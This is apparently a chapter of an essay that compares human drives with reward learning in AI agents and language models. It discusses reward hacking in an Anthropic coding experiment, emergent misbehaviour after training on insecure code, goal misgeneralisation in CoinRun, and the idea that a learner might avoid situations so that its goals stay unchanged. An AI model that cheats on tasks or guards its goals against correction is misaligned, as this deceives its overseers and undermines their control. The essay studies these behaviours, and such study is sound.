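Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for useful drives in a harder setting and then tested how easily a change in the surroundings could ruin them. His agents had to find keys and open doors in small simulated rooms. Besides a reward for finishing the task, they had four needs, which they could satisfy by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, or opening or closing a door. As in Keramati and Gutkin's theory of hunger and thirst, the reward was the fall in a total drive:

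V(h) = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

V is the drive, not a learned value. Each h is the current level of a need, between 0 and 1, and each w is that need's weight. Each search adjusted twelve numbers: the weights, how much each event relieved its need, and how fast the need returned. One search moved towards the best candidates so far, while another picked candidates at random. Each tried 120 sets of drives on two tasks. Metoyer then trained new agents with the best set from each search, including on a task that neither search had used. The table gives the average success rate throughout training, so an agent that learns sooner scores higher.

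| Drives | DoorKey (used in the search) | UnlockPickup (used in the search) | KeyCorridor (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the task reward | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| A bonus for novelty | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Best from random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| Best from guided search | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Designed by hand | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

Adding a few simple drives raised agents' success rate on a task from almost zero to almost half, averaged over training. The hand-designed drives did much better on the new task, but Metoyer had specified which key and which door mattered in that task. He used only one new task, though he had publicly committed to his tests before seeing any results.

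Next, Metoyer added a button that set every need to zero. Each need starts an episode at 0.5. In the set of weights from the guided search, the weight for picking something up is 0.632, so satisfying this need brings a reward of 0.632 × 0.5² = 0.16. All four needs together can bring 0.64, and pressing the button on the first step brings all of it at once. An ideal agent would press the button once and then solve the task, since the task reward is still available and further presses can't raise the total.

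The agents didn't do this. In new training runs on DoorKey, their average success fell from 0.829 without the button to 0.136 with it, which is lower than agents with no drives achieved. By the end of training, the agents pressed the button on only 7.9% of steps, while an agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press it on 14.3%. So although the result looks like that of the rats that pressed a lever for electrical stimulation, most of the agents had failed to learn anything else rather than become obsessed with the button. The reason may be that after a press, the need to pick something up stays at zero for the rest of the episode, so finding the key, the first step towards the door, brings no reward.

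Unlike the woman who refuses heroin, these agents had access to the button from the start of training, before they had learned to value anything else. They also had no world model to predict its effects.

Metoyer's experiments include both halves of the two-way test on the same task, DoorKey. When he added the drives from the guided search to the task reward, success rose by 0.55. When he kept those drives and added a button to the surroundings that satisfied every need at once, success fell by 0.69. Neither the drives nor the surroundings clearly matter more, because the answer depends on which changes we compare, as it did with the child and her friend. Adding that button is an extreme change.

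### The same reward, different goals

We can't infer an agent's goal from its success rate alone, because it may succeed while pursuing the wrong goal. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character crosses a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, agents often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that a learner keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than what the reward was meant to teach.

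Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin that is always at the right-hand end of the training levels. An agent that seeks coins and an agent that runs to the right both get 10 in every level, with the same prediction errors, so the reward does not favour either goal. The goal an agent learns must then depend on something else, such as which pattern the network picks up more easily. The training levels matter too, since agents pursued the wrong goal much less often when even a small share of the levels had the coin in other places.

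People can face the same ambiguity. A boy whose father praises him whenever he wins at chess may come to want victory, chess or his father's approval. His reward function can't determine which he wants as long as the three go together. But the boy is still learning, whereas the CoinRun agents had stopped by the time the coin moved. If his father praises him after a defeat, he can find out which of the three was rewarding. So this kind of error should last longest in people who rarely meet a situation that would correct it, such as the younger sibling who never looks beyond an older one's hobbies.

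Language models provide a different example, in which the learner's understanding of its own behaviour seems to affect what it learns. Models trained to write insecure code sometimes start behaving badly in unrelated conversations. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models trained on such code with the added instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When the researchers removed the instruction after training, the models very rarely behaved badly.

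The models had still learned the bad behaviour, but the instruction during training had changed the situations in which it appeared. It came back when the researchers told the models they were evil, and to some degree even when the instruction only mentioned writing secure or insecure code. A shard theorist might compare this to a man who is ruthless at poker and gentle at home.

Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), tests the method on harmless traits. The researchers trained a model on half of a set of 3,372 instructions to give answers that were both playful and brief, then tested it on the other half. When they asked for brevity during training, the model's later answers were almost as playful as they would have been otherwise, but showed almost none of the brevity.

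This may be because the request leaves training with little to change. Suppose all the training answers are brief, and the model normally answers briefly 20% of the time. Training then has to close a gap of 80 percentage points, which changes how the model answers in general. If a request for brevity already raises the figure to 95%, the gap is only 5 points. Similarly, the rats that already expected sugar water after a sound learned little about an added cue. Consistent with this explanation, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a finding that the method works better when the instruction produces the unwanted trait more strongly before training. But many instructions don't produce it. The researchers tried ten rewordings of one instruction before settling on "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor."

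These experiments kept the training examples fixed and didn't use a reward. A 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, is closer to the question. It used reinforcement learning on programming tasks at which a model could cheat. The model learned to cheat and then also misbehaved in other settings. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated and was still rewarded for it, but it misbehaved much less elsewhere.

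If people learn in a similar way, what a reward teaches them depends on what they think they are doing. Two girls might both win admiration for lying convincingly, one in a card game that calls for bluffing and the other to a teacher. Even if the rewards were equally large, we would expect only the second girl to become more dishonest. Byrnes could accept this, because in his model reward strengthens thoughts as well as movements, and the girls are thinking different things. But some of the difference between their later goals would then come from the world model, not the reward function.

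### From people to machines

The 2022 dispute began with the inference that because people don't mainly seek reward, machines need not seek it either. Christiano thought human brains contain too much besides reward learning to support this. In another exchange, he wrote that natural selection had favoured animals that pursued things in the world for millions of generations, and that it could shape both the kind of reward learning they used and what was added to it. If so, we would expect people to care about the world even if most reward learners care only about reward.

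Christiano put this in terms of probabilities. Let A be the claim that reward learners usually come to care about other things, and B the claim that they usually care about reward. The observation that people care about the world should change the odds between A and B by the factor

P(people care about the world, if A) / P(people care about the world, if B)

Christiano's example used 80% for the lower probability. The higher one can't exceed 100%, so the factor is at most 1/0.8 = 1.25. Someone who first thought A and B equally likely would raise their probability of A from 50% to at most 56%. Christiano thought the true effect was even smaller. Turner put the lower probability at about 20%, so the factor could be as high as about 5, which would raise the probability of A from 50% to as much as 83%.

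They differed so much because they disagreed about what selection would favour. Turner imagined an ancestor who cared only about the pleasant feelings he got from eating, having sex and watching the birth of his son. Doing these things was usually the best way to get the feelings, so this man might have left as many descendants as anyone else. A reader asked whether he would die to save his children. Turner replied that he probably wouldn't, unless he had learned to find such sacrifices rewarding in some other way, and counted this as perhaps one bit of evidence against his own argument, halving its odds. Neither man based his probability on data, so the calculation only shows where they disagree.

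Byrnes would have limited the argument to learners that plan with a world model, among which he includes people, and claimed only that such a learner won't necessarily try to maximise reward. If finishing a task and getting a reward go together in its early experience, it may come to want to finish the task, to get the reward, or both. If it mainly wants to finish the task, and can foresee situations in which the task and the reward no longer go together, it may avoid those situations so that its goals don't change, much as people avoid addictive drugs.

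Christiano doubted that this would happen unless the reward matched the task perfectly. Suppose people rate a machine's answers, giving 8 to an honest answer and 8.5 to a slightly flattering one. The machine can't avoid questions the way it can avoid a drug, so small differences like this would come up all the time, and each would push it a little further towards whatever earns the higher rating. Byrnes replied to a similar point that other features of the learning process could outweigh a small difference in reward. That is possible, but he would have to show it for a particular learner.

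Byrnes's version is easier to defend than Turner's because it needs only one clear case. People may not be that case, since Christiano can always attribute their goals to some other part of the brain. The CoinRun agents are a clearer case because they had no evolved instincts and learned only from reward, yet they still ran past the coin that earned it. But they were far too simple to have any idea of reward, so they are weak evidence about a machine that understands how people train it.

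### From machines back to people

Simulations are most useful for understanding people when they show that something is possible. The thirsty learners show that an inborn reward can improve fitness without tracking it closely, and CoinRun shows that a reward can leave open which goal a learner will pursue. Both results follow from how learning works and should hold for any brain that learns in a broadly similar way. But we can't use the size of a simulated effect, such as the gain of 0.55 on DoorKey, to estimate how far a stronger wish for approval would change a teenager's plans.

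The gridworld agents had no bodies or caregivers. Metoyer's agents had four needs, none of them social, and began every episode with the same needs at the same level. People grow up slowly, among others who choose many of their early experiences, and their drives change with age. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that living things adapt at many levels, from single cells upwards, and that current artificial networks are more fragile. None of the simulations included anything like admiration, the drive that Byrnes's account of long-term goals depends on most.

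Before language models receive any reward, they learn to imitate an enormous amount of human writing, including what people say about ambition, guilt and kindness. Inoculation prompting works only because the model has already learned what "evil" means. A newborn has drives but no such concepts, so a language model at the start of reward training is more like someone who has absorbed a culture without ever having been hungry or lonely. Its behaviour might therefore help test Millidge's theory that values come largely from language. But the text came from people who had human drives, so a model that writes as if it wanted friends may do so because of the reward functions of the people it imitates.
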